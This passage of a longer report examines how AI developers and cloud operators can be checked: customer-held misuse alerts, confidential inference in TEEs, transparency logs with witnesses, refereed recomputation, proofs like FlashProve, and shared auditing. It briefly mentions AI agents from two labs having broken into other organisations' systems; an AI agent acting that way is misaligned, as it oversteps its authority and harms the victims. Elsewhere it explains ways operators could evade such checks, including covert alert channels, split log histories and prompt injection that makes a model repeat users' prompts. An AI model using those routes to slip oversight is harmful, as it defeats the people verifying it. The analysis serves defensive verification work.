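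In September Anthropic announced its own customer-held alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own accounts at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this data and sends warnings to the customer. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays the cloud provider for storing and moving the data. Customers can't just opt out of monitoring. As The Stack points out, they still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can examine. By late November the system was in beta.

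Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions initially differed more. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), described the dispute in August as one about how much raw content a vendor needs in addition to the alert. Anthropic wanted enough to investigate a case, while OpenAI was willing to keep only the alert and leave the case with the customer. Anthropic's new system also leaves the case with the customer.

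Warning the customer works well if a thief has stolen its password or one employee has gone rogue, because the customer wants to find out, but it works badly if the customer's own management is behind the misuse. OpenAI can still act in that case, because it also receives a warning and can use it to decide whether to cut the customer off. Anthropic's announcement does not state whether Anthropic receives a copy of the warnings it sends to customers. Under its earlier zero-retention agreements, Anthropic stored the results of its automatic safety checks but not the prompts.

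### What leaves with an alert

When OpenAI's system raises an alert, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity. The customer may send OpenAI some of the content to appeal a decision or help an investigation. Suspected child sexual abuse material, which American law requires OpenAI to report, is an exception. OpenAI keeps images flagged as this material and its staff review them, even for customers with zero retention.

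A label that gives only a category and a severity leaves OpenAI with little to act on. Suppose a customer has a million conversations a month, and ten of them belong to real attacks. A detector that catches nine of these and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms. OpenAI would see roughly 1,009 labels and have no way to tell which nine were real. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details of how it would handle false alarms. Much of this work falls to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* makes the same point about Anthropic's system, where the customer has to staff the queue of alerts.

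Even short alerts can leak secrets if the company that controls the monitoring software is dishonest. An alert that names one of 32 categories and one of eight levels of severity has 256 possible values, so it can carry eight bits, or about one letter of text. The company could use these values as a code and send out a 32-byte encryption key in 32 alerts. More plausibly, it could add new categories over time until the alerts described much of what its customers were doing. A published list of categories and a cap on the number of alerts would limit both kinds of leak.

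OpenAI's staff may have no copy of the customer's key, but OpenAI's software needs either the key or the decrypted text to scan for patterns. Scanning in a TEE with attested key release, rather than on an ordinary server, would help keep OpenAI's administrators from accessing either. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't say which the company uses. Gogia told CBINEWS that such systems are entirely feasible and that verifying them is the hard part.

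### How a developer could still read a prompt

Even when a customer holds the logs, the developer's administrators can still copy the original prompt from an ordinary server while the model answers it. Customer-held storage therefore limits only what the developer can do with the stored copy. The customer still relies on the developer's policy of making no other copies, as it would under any zero-retention agreement.

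OpenAI's Private Inference is meant to close this gap. The company introduced it in September 2026 and began testing it with a small group of business customers on 25 November. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that it processes prompts in "attested confidential environments", OpenAI's term for TEEs. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* adds that OpenAI had not disclosed the system's technical details, its testers or its launch date. According to a job advertisement for the team, the aim is to keep users' data private "even from OpenAI".

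TEEs don't achieve that by themselves. If OpenAI writes the software, approves each version and keeps the code private, TEEs restrain the cloud host and OpenAI's ordinary staff, but the company could still approve a version that copies prompts. The confidential inference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic has the same limit. *OpenPcc* notes that Anthropic has published neither programs nor source code for it, so a user could not tell whether a version leaks data.

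Google's service protects data better against individual employees than against Google itself. NCC Group concluded that Google had greatly limited the risk of exposure unless the organisation as a whole decided to expose the data.

Apple would find it harder to read prompts secretly because it would have to put the leaky program in its public log, where researchers could find it. But it could instead certify a machine that ignores the rules, or change the phone software that checks the log. Meta has less control over the hardware and the log, but a back door in a program that nobody can rebuild might go unnoticed even after Meta publishes the program's fingerprint. Both services restrain their developers to some extent, mainly because the developers risk getting caught.

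*OpenPcc* restrains the developer most, at least in theory, because chip makers vouch for the hardware and anyone can compare the running program with its source. It remains a research prototype, and a provider that owns the machines could still attack the chips physically. Someone also has to review the source again after every change. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private computing work, lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems. A provider may need to fix a dangerous flaw within hours, which leaves outside reviewers little time to check that the fix does nothing else.

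## Checking providers with shared logs, repeated computation and proofs

A provider that publishes fingerprints of its software could later delete an embarrassing one. It could also show one list to researchers and a different list to a customer it wants to spy on. A transparency log, which is a public, append-only record, helps outsiders detect both. But a log covers only what someone has recorded in it. To check whether a result is correct, an outsider can have a second provider repeat the computation or ask the first provider for a cryptographic proof.

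### How outsiders check that a log only grew

The log's operator arranges the entries in a hash tree. Suppose a log holds the fingerprints of six versions of a model server's software. The operator hashes each entry to get h1 to h6, then keeps hashing pairs of results until a single hash, the root, remains:

- h12 = hash(h1, h2), h34 = hash(h3, h4), h56 = hash(h5, h6)
- h1234 = hash(h12, h34)
- root = hash(h1234, h56)

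The operator signs and publishes the root. Changing one character in any entry changes the root, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different set of entries with the same root.

A user's app that is using version 3 can check that version 3 is in the log without downloading the rest. The operator sends the app h4, h12 and h56, which together form an inclusion proof. The app computes h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h56 to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, version 3 is in the log. An inclusion proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and one for a billion entries needs about 30.

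When the developer releases versions 7 and 8, the new root is hash(h1234, hash(h56, h78)). The operator can send an auditor h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor computes the old root from the first two and the new root from all three. If both match the signed roots, the log still contains the old entries, unchanged. If the operator had altered version 3 in the meantime, h1234 would be different and wouldn't produce the old root. The auditor needs to store only the last root it checked, which is 32 bytes long.

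Operators can log other things this way, such as the checkpoint they loaded or the training data they used. They would normally log hashes rather than the contents. For anything short, such as a prompt, they should add a random number before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash a list of likely prompts and look for matches.

Neither proof reveals whether the operator failed to log something. The usual remedy is for the user's app to refuse anything that isn't in the log. Apple's phones, for example, send prompts only to servers running logged software. This check depends on attestation, because the phone needs evidence of what software a server is running before it can look that software up in the log.

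### Two histories from one log

An operator can cheat by keeping two trees. It shows one to the public and another, which includes a software version that copies prompts, to a single customer. The customer's app receives a valid inclusion proof, and researchers who check the public tree find nothing wrong. The operator might do this for its own purposes or because of a secret government order.

If the customer and a researcher compared roots, they would have two conflicting statements signed by the operator, who would struggle to explain them. But ordinary users don't compare roots, and an attacker who controls a user's internet connection can stop that user from doing so.

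Witnesses solve this by comparing roots for all users. A witness is an independent party that stores the last root it signed. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness the new root and a proof that the new tree extends the old one. The witness checks the proof and, if it is valid, signs the new root. Users' apps accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of dishonest witnesses an operator needs to get two conflicting histories accepted depends on how many signatures an app requires. Suppose there are ten witnesses and the app requires seven signatures. Two conflicting histories need 14 signatures in total, so at least four witnesses must sign both. An honest witness never does this, because the second history does not extend the first, so the operator needs at least four dishonest witnesses. In general, with n witnesses and t required signatures, it needs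 at least 2t − n. If the app required only five signatures, the operator would need no dishonest witnesses, because it could show one history to five honest witnesses and the other to the remaining five.

In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2016), Ewa Syta and colleagues showed that this can work with very large groups. More than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in under two seconds. In their design, the witnesses pass messages along a tree and merge their signatures into one, so users do not have to download thousands. A user can check the merged signature offline, so the method still works when an attacker controls the user's connection. The witnesses make sure that researchers can see the same version of the logged software as the customer, but they do not judge whether it is safe and would sign a root that covers a leaky version.

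Web browsers instead protect people by requiring more than one log. A website's certificate is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to that site, and an attacker with a fraudulent certificate can impersonate the site. Chrome and Safari accept a new certificate only if it carries receipts from at least two logs with different operators. A receipt is only a promise to publish the certificate soon, so a dishonest operator could issue one for a fraudulent certificate and never publish it. The certificate would still appear in the other operator's log, but if one company ran both logs, it could leave the certificate out of both. Until 2022, Chrome required one of the logs to be Google's.

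AI services could adopt both rules. Apple keeps the log of its own server software, so in principle it could show one user a different version from the one others see. Requiring several outside witnesses would make that much harder.

### Starting a divided system without a partner

Splitting a system among organisations requires finding organisations willing to take part. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes how existing systems did this. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, split its usage statistics with a non-profit group, and engineers on such projects struggled to test software across organisations with different release schedules. Meta at first needed months to add each new advertiser to a system that measures the effect of advertisements. Companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers avoided these problems by running all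 the divided hardware themselves, so customers had to trust the companies to have set it up honestly.

The researchers' alternative is to let one developer set up the whole system while giving users a way to catch it cheating. The developer rents TEEs from different clouds, preferably with different makes of chip, and publishes its source code. Each TEE contains a small fixed program, the framework, that runs the developer's application:

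1. The user's app checks the attestation to confirm that the genuine framework is running.
2. To update the application, the developer signs the new code and sends it to the framework.
3. The framework tells users that an update is coming and gives them the new code's hash, before the new code runs.
4. Users or auditors compare this hash with the log and with the published source.
5. The framework runs the application in a sandbox, a restricted area from which the new code cannot suppress the warning.

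The framework's measurement stays the same when the application changes, so users, unlike Signal's, don't have to move their secrets to a new enclave at every update.

The published design uses the existing log for website certificates. The developer puts the code's hash in the certificate's "subject key identifier" field, which normally identifies the certificate's public key. Looking up a certificate in Google's log took 35 milliseconds. The team did not submit test entries, to avoid cluttering a log that others rely on. In a revised version, Dauterman and colleagues dropped the outside log and had every TEE keep its own list of past hashes. Users compare the lists, and one honest TEE is enough to reveal that another has changed its history.

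The team tested the framework with an application that produces one custodian's part of a threshold signature.

| How the application ran | Time per signature share | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 10.2 ms | |
| In the sandbox | 14.9 ms | 46.1% |
| In the sandbox, inside a TEE | 15.8 ms | 54.9% |

Nearly all of the slowdown came from the sandbox, and five milliseconds hardly matter for a signature. A 50% increase would be very expensive for a model that runs on thousands of GPUs, though the sandbox would not apply to most of that work, which happens on the GPU. The test used a single Amazon server, so it did not measure delays between clouds or the work of supporting several kinds of TEE.

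Users can see that the code changed, but they still have to work out what the change does. The framework does not protect them from a bug or a well-hidden back door in the published code. Dauterman and colleagues suggest that the developer of a very sensitive system might give up the ability to update it, but the developer would then be unable to repair it. The framework also does not protect against physical attacks such as DDRop.

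### A common format for the records

An auditor comparing records from three clouds may find three formats that cover different information. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for such records. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the confidential computing company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation announced in August 2026 that it would govern the specification.

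TRACE is a record format for AI agents. Each record covers the software that a machine started, as an ordinary attestation does, along with the policies that applied to an agent, the sensitivity of its data and the tools it used. The hardware's signature links all of these. The format reuses existing internet standards for attestation and adds a draft standard for placing records in a transparency log, so that an operator cannot later replace a record unnoticed.

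A TRACE record contains what the measured software reported, which may differ from what an AI agent did. In NEAR AI's breach, an attacker took control of genuine, correctly attested software, and software compromised this way could write false records or none. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, therefore overstated what TRACE can do when he said that its general adoption would let people "prove what they actually did", referring to AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE reference library in ten weeks, but download counts for such libraries include automatic installations by test systems, so they are weak evidence that companies use it.

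### Finding one wrong step among 1,024

A log can correctly record that a training run took place even if the operator tampered with the result. The simplest check is to have another provider repeat the run. If the two results differ, one provider must be wrong, but the customer does not know which and may not be able to afford a third run.

In 2011 the cryptographers Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described refereed delegation, an efficient way to settle such disputes. Suppose providers A and B each run the same 1,024 training steps from the same starting weights but finish with different weights. Each has recorded a hash of its state after every step. A referee compares these hashes one pair at a time, and each comparison halves the range of steps in dispute.

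Suppose B altered step 700. The hashes agree after step 512, so the dispute lies in the second half. They differ after step 768, agree after 640 and differ after 704. They then agree after 672, 688 and 696, differ after 700, and agree after 698 and 699. After these ten comparisons, the referee knows that A and B had identical weights after step 699 and different ones after step 700. It performs step 700 itself, using the agreed weights and the examples for that step, and finds that A was right. Each comparison halves the range of steps in dispute, so ten are enough for 1,024 (2¹⁰) steps, and a run of a million steps would need only 20.

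The referee does less than a thousandth of the original work, but for a large model, rerunning even one step may need many GPUs. Verde, a system the company Gensyn published in 2025, continues the search inside the disputed step until it finds a single operation in dispute, such as one multiplication of two tables of numbers. If a step contains 100,000 operations, the search takes 17 more halvings, and the referee can then repeat that one operation on an ordinary computer.

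The method gives the right answer as long as at least one of the two providers is honest. If both return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute for the referee to resolve. This could happen because they collude or because both installed the same faulty software.

Repeating every step doubles the bill, so a customer might repeat only a sample. If an operator altered 100 of the 1,024 steps and a second provider repeated 50 chosen at random, the second provider would have about a 99% chance of repeating at least one altered step. If the operator altered only one step, the chance would be under 5%. Random checks therefore work well against a provider that cuts corners throughout to save money, but they would probably miss a saboteur who needs to alter only a few steps.

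### Honest computers that disagree

Two honest providers can get different results from the same calculation because computers round decimal numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps four digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, and adding 0.4 again still gives 1,000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001.

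GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different types of GPU group them differently, so their results can differ slightly. In training, these differences grow because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. When a model writes an answer, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words it picks, and everything after that word may be different.

The checker could accept small differences, but a dishonest provider could then make small changes within the tolerance. Gensyn instead wrote GPU routines that always add in the same order, so that different GPUs give exactly the same result. These routines are somewhat slower because they cannot use the order that suits each chip best. In 2025, engineers at Thinking Machines Lab solved a related problem, in which an answer varied with the number of other requests the GPU was handling. Their solution reduced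 throughput by about 20%.

### A second provider is a second place to steal from

To repeat a computation, the second provider usually needs the weights and the training data or prompts. So a developer that wants to catch one provider altering a model has to give another provider a full copy, and a thief can then steal the model from either of them.

Some checks on answers need less computation. They compare short fingerprints of the model's activations, which can be as small as 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. But Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the checker still needs the weights, the readable prompt and the seed, the number that determined the model's random choices. Customers of a closed model have neither the weights nor the seed, and often cannot see the developer's instructions.

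Repeating a computation elsewhere sometimes adds little exposure of weights or customer data. A developer that rents a cloud for serving already has its own copy of the weights, and can repeat a sample of answers on its own machines. If it uses test prompts that look like ordinary traffic, no customer text leaves the cloud. An auditor can send test prompts too, but a provider that recognises the auditor's account can give it better service than other customers. A second provider can also repeat the computation inside a TEE, but then the check also depends on the chip's security.

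Multi-party computation is another way to keep the checkers from seeing what they check. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes protocols that verify a model's output through systems designed to keep inputs private. One protocol, built on SIGMA, was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof then available for one pass through the seven-billion-weight model Llama-2-7B. The paper acknowledges that the protocols' guarantees differ from those of a proof. SIGMA is also so slow that the protocol would suit only occasional checks.

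### Checking an answer without repeating it

A cryptographic proof needs no second provider. It exploits the fact that checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose a provider claims that

(1 2 / 3 4) × (5 6 / 7 8) = (19 22 / 43 50),

where each bracket is a table with two rows. Rather than multiply the tables again, the checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and multiplies the second table by them. This gives 5 + 18 = 23 and 7 + 24 = 31. Multiplying the first table by 23 and 31 gives 85 and 193. Multiplying the claimed result by 1 and 3 also gives 85 and 193, so it passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would be 196 and the check would fail.

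The check saves nothing on tables this small, but on tables of 1,024 by 1,024 it takes about three million small multiplications, compared with about a billion for the full multiplication. The provider must not know the random numbers in advance, or it could prepare a wrong table that passes. So it first commits to its results by publishing a hash of them. Many proof systems then calculate the "random" numbers from that hash, which lets the provider produce the whole proof without waiting for the checker.

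A proof for a language model has to cover every operation, not only multiplication, and still be short. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights from the checker. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a fingerprint, and proves that weights matching the commitment produce the given answer from the given prompt.

### FlashProve

Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference, a way of "signing" a model's outputs so that others can trace them to particular weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* quotes this commitment and notes that developers themselves have reason to want provable inference, since it could expose insiders who tamper with a deployed model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced the result, FlashProve, on 2 November. Its authors include researchers at the Swiss university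 EPFL and at MIT.

The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports these figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving, on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
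| Time to check it, without a GPU | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| Preparation for each model | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| Overhead per GPU, compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times, and 94 at the heaviest load |

A proof for 1,024 tokens thus takes a little over nine seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's comparison with an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. Another company, Attestable, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not released its code.

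Even so, proving everything would be very expensive. The factor of 72 compares FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, on reading prompts. A provider would need about 576 GPUs to prove all the prompt reading that one eight-GPU server can do. Reading takes less GPU time per token than writing, so the factor would probably be lower for a service that writes long answers.

Random audits would take much less computation. Suppose a provider secretly sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model, and an auditor picks 300 past requests at random and demands proofs. The chance that all 300 went to the right model is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor catches the provider about 95% of the time. Producing 300 proofs at full length would take about 47 minutes on one GPU, and checking them would take about 85 minutes. Unless customers keep their own copies and request the proofs themselves,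 the provider would have to keep the prompts and answers until the audit, which conflicts with promises not to store them.

FlashProve is not ready for such audits. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, while a long conversation or a program's source code can be many times longer. It works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their weights for each token. It also assumes that the same input always produces the same output, whereas most services add some randomness. Infobae reports that the proof does not hide the model's architecture and that the time taken to produce it might reveal something about the weights.

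The bigger obstacle is that FlashProve proves answers from a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while ordinary services use rounded decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the team compared 192 ordinary answers with the whole-number version's choices, and none matched at every token. An honest provider using rounded decimals would therefore fail an exact check. FlashProve has a looser setting that accepts some departures from the model's first choice, but an answer that passes might not have come from the model at all. A provider could avoid the problem by serving the whole-number version to everyone.

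Ticong also notes that customers need to get the model's fingerprint from a trusted source other than the provider. Otherwise, the provider can commit to a cheap model, call it the expensive one and still produce a valid proof for every answer. A proof covers only the tokens that the provider and the customer agreed to check. The main speed test checked one generated token per request, although checking the whole reply made no measurable difference to speed.

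A mathematical proof about software applies to the working program only as far as the mathematics matches the code. The team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to show that its slower checking program accepts only valid claims. That program and the faster one for daily use gave the same verdict in all tests. But Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe exactly the same system.

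### Proving a sample of the work

Later in November, Liang Song, an independent researcher, proposed proving ordinary decimal calculations directly. In FlashProve-Next, the provider runs its normal software and records intermediate results. It then proves only a random sample of the operations, and each sampled result must be correct to within the rounding error expected from the provider's hardware.

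If half of the work is wrong, a random sample of 105 operations misses every error with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The sample depends on a hash of the provider's results, so a cheating provider can make a trivial change to them and get a new sample. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts, so the chance that any succeeds is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion. The full system takes three such samples, 315 operations in all.

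A provider can still cheat on slightly less than half of the work in every answer and always pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 691 operations per sample instead of 105, so proving takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Song also lists cheats that the system does not try to stop. He estimates that one would save about 70% of the work of processing a long prompt, but he has not measured how it affects the quality of the answers.

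In Song's own tests, generating a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU, and a basic check of the eight-megabyte proof took about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The model is hundreds of times smaller than the one Anthropic used, and the test used a weaker security setting than the one described above.

### Copying leaves the answer unchanged

All these methods are good at catching a provider that changes something. They do much less about a provider that changes nothing:

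| What the operator does | Log combined with attestation | Repeated computation | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites an old record | Detects it | No help | No help |
| Serves a smaller model | Detects it, if the measurement covers the weights | Detects it | Detects it |
| Poisons a training step | Detects it only if it changes logged code or data | Detects it, if somebody repeats that step | FlashProve does not cover training |
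| Runs the model for a forbidden customer | Detects it only if the measured software logs every request | No help | No help |
| Copies prompts or weights from memory | Detects it only if the copying requires changed software | No help | No help |

Shared logs, repeated computation and proofs can all fail to detect an operator's administrator copying the weights from an ordinary server while it is answering questions. The server still runs the software listed in the log, and the log keeps growing correctly. A second provider that repeats the computation gets the same answers, and the proofs are valid because the right weights produced those answers. A TEE's memory encryption would make the copying harder, but a technician with an interposer might still defeat it without changing the software.

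According to Song, a proof shows that the provider has a record of a correct computation, but not which GPU performed it. An operator could therefore take stolen weights to another building, run the model there without the owner's safeguards, and still supply a valid proof for every answer.

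## Employing several outside auditors

To find out who has a key to the server room, or whether an administrator copied a file, an outside auditor has to read the access records, inspect the machines and question the staff. A proof that a model gave the right answer does not show either of these things. An operator may find it harder to mislead three auditors than one, depending on how the auditors share the work.

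If three auditors repeat the same check, one may catch what the others miss. But each needs the same confidential material, so the operator must show its source code to three organisations instead of one. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak rises to about 3%. No auditor can block another, and an operator that receives two good reports and a bad one will be tempted to publish only the good ones.

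If each auditor examines a different part of the system, such as the source code, the data centre or the staff's access rights, a leak from one auditor exposes only the part they examined. But no auditor checks another's work, so a careless auditor leaves their part of the system unexamined. An auditor who finishes late can also delay the overall verdict.

Under the strictest rule, every auditor must approve before the operator can act, for example by exporting weights or installing new software. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe system, and they make their mistakes independently. The chance that all five pass it is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If the operator needed only one approval and could ask all five, the chance that at least one passes it would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and each additional auditor would raise it.

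Requiring unanimous approval, however, exposes as much of the operator's information as having auditors repeat the same check, because each approver needs enough evidence to judge the whole request. It also gives each approver a veto. If each wrongly and independently objects to 5% of safe systems, the five of them would block 23%. As with approvals for exporting weights, an auditor can only enforce its veto if it holds something the operator needs, such as a share of the decryption key.

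### Four reviews that missed the same flaw

Those calculations assume that auditors make their mistakes independently. Companies that run models in TEEs provided a test of this assumption in 2026, because they publish enough code and attestations for volunteers to audit them without permission.

The flaw in Venice's encryption let anyone in control of Venice's servers substitute their own reply key. Volunteers could have found it, but Miller reports that four volunteer reviews since March had looked at the same code and missed it. Miller wrote one of them and Juraj Bednar, who founded a hackerspace in Slovakia, wrote two, so the four reviews came from at most three people.

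KTibow, who reported the flaw, pointed out that it exposed users' prompts as well as the model's answers, because Venice or Phala could insert an instruction telling the model to repeat all previous content. According to Venice's documentation, only the TEE can decrypt a user's prompts. Even if that is true, it doesn't protect the user if the TEE then repeats the prompts to someone else.

The reviewers' method probably explains the miss. As Miller describes it, they collect the attestation evidence and look for a place where the host could change what runs, or what it can reach, without the attestation showing it. The reply key isn't such a place, because the attestation stays true when somebody swaps the key. A second reviewer who applies the same method to the same files will tend to miss the same flaw. KTibow had instead started by asking who actually serves the models that other companies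 resell.

A simple calculation shows how much a shared method matters. Suppose the method can reveal half of all flaws, and each reviewer who uses it has an 80% chance of finding any one of those. One reviewer then misses 60% of all flaws. Four reviewers would all miss 50.1%, nearly all of it in the half that the method cannot reveal. If their mistakes were independent, they would all miss only 0.6⁴, or 13%. A fifth reviewer using the same method would find almost nothing new, whereas one using another method might find many of the remaining flaws.

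Shared tools have the same effect. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?* gave only one model, from Venice, an overall pass in its automated checks. That model had failed one check, but the check did not count towards the result for its type of service. The site warned that passing was not enough, and its written verdict on Venice was much less favourable. It also disclosed that a verification program it inherits from Phala reads signed statements from NVIDIA and Intel without checking the signatures. Any other reviewer who relies on that program has the same gap. By contrast, a different client program detected a live substitution that month, of a Qwen model for one from DeepSeek, by comparing the name of the model it got with the name it had asked for.

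Customers had little professional auditing to rely on. According to Miller, the only professional audit was the firm zkSecurity's 2025 audit of a component that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice's encrypted service all build on. He knew of no private inference provider with a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) that covered this software.

### An open door, written down in August

NEAR AI's reviewers came closer. Teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had published reviews of all the software images NEAR AI had released since July, of which there were dozens. In August it noted that the model server's control routes had no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between those routes and the outside world. Teemoon later wrote that its audits had "recorded the open door" but missed both steps of November's attack, the route that could run code and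 the bug in the proxy.

Dividing the work among several auditors might not have helped. Suppose one auditor examines the model server and another examines the proxy. The first finds that the server doesn't require a password, but rates this as minor because outsiders can't get past the proxy. The second finds that the proxy sometimes lets through a stray request, but rates this as minor because they assume the server requires a password. Both ratings are reasonable, but together the two flaws let an outsider reach the server without a password. Someone would need to read all the auditors' reports to look for such combinations, and that person would have access to most of the information the division was meant to keep separate.

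Teemoon also could not make NEAR AI set a password. Teemoon's warning was public for more than two months before the attack, so in this case a single auditor whose findings the operator had to answer might have achieved more than several auditors it could ignore.

### Auditors chosen by lot in Gujarat

Unlike a volunteer, a paid auditor may have a reason to hide what they find if the company under audit can choose a more agreeable auditor next year. The best evidence on this comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year randomised trial involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator.

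Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and measured what came out of their pipes and chimneys. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for false reports, and they could not audit the same plant for more than three years running. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

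The trial covered 473 plants. About half carried on as before, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

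Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. A research summary by Duflo and colleagues reports that auditors under the old system found 7% of plants over the limit for airborne particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones improved most, presumably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them.

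By the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms were working under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared each firm's audits under the two systems, so the same firms reported more truthfully when the plant they audited did not pay them. 3ie, an organisation that supported the trial, reports that the regulator responded by changing its rules to make audits independent.

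Each plant in the trial had only one full auditor, and colleges that could never compete for the work rechecked a fifth of the readings. An AI operator could do the same while showing a second organisation confidential material from only a fifth of the visits, and the first auditor wouldn't know which ones. The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, for example, a plant could bribe its randomly assigned auditor.

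The results carry over best to checks that have a right answer, such as whether a server loaded the published software or whether a repeated training step gives the same weights. They carry over less well to judgments on which two honest experts may differ, such as "these safeguards are adequate". Paying auditors to agree on these would reward the opinion others are most likely to share. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever commissions the checks secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could do this with a deliberately flawed copy of an operator's system. Random assignment would also be harder in AI, because few organisations can audit a frontier developer, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to draw from.

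### Two accounting firms for one company

Since 1966, listed companies in France have had to employ two firms to audit them jointly. H3C, then the country's audit regulator, wrote in *Joint audit in France* (2022) that the rule was meant to improve the quality and independence of audits after serious failures in company reporting. Lawmakers later extended it to banks and political parties. Denmark repealed a similar law. France was the only European country with the requirement when the Erasmus Competition & Regulation institute reviewed the subject.

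It is hard to tell whether the second firm helps. Mazars' *Joint audit series, Part 3* reports a 2012 Swedish study which found that companies that chose to have two auditors had better credit ratings, but Mazars is an audit firm that competes for such work. Those companies may also have been more careful to begin with. French comparisons have a similar problem. *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Richard, Francis and Vanstraelen, 2009) found that companies with less family control and more scattered shareholders were more likely to pick one of the four largest firms, and even more likely to pick two. Differences between pairs of auditors may therefore reflect differences between the companies that chose them. *Mandatory joint audit and audit quality* lists among earlier work a 2020 report by the International Federation of Accountants whose title includes its conclusion, "No clear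 evidence".

Uneven division of work between the auditors is a better documented practical problem. H2A's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* reports that the French regulator found cases of this, and that it made the system inefficient. The Danish law had no rule on how to divide the work. Each firm may then assume that the other has checked, so a report signed by both can rest on only one firm's audit.

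An AI audit by two organisations that must agree on one report resembles a joint financial audit, so any law requiring such an AI audit should state how much each organisation must examine for itself. The accounting results transfer poorly to AI because accountants check figures against long-settled standards, while AI auditors are still working out theirs. French companies also hire both of their auditors, so a second firm does not remove the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat.

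### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same with "employee-like access". By December both companies had picked several evaluators, though no law required them to have more than one.

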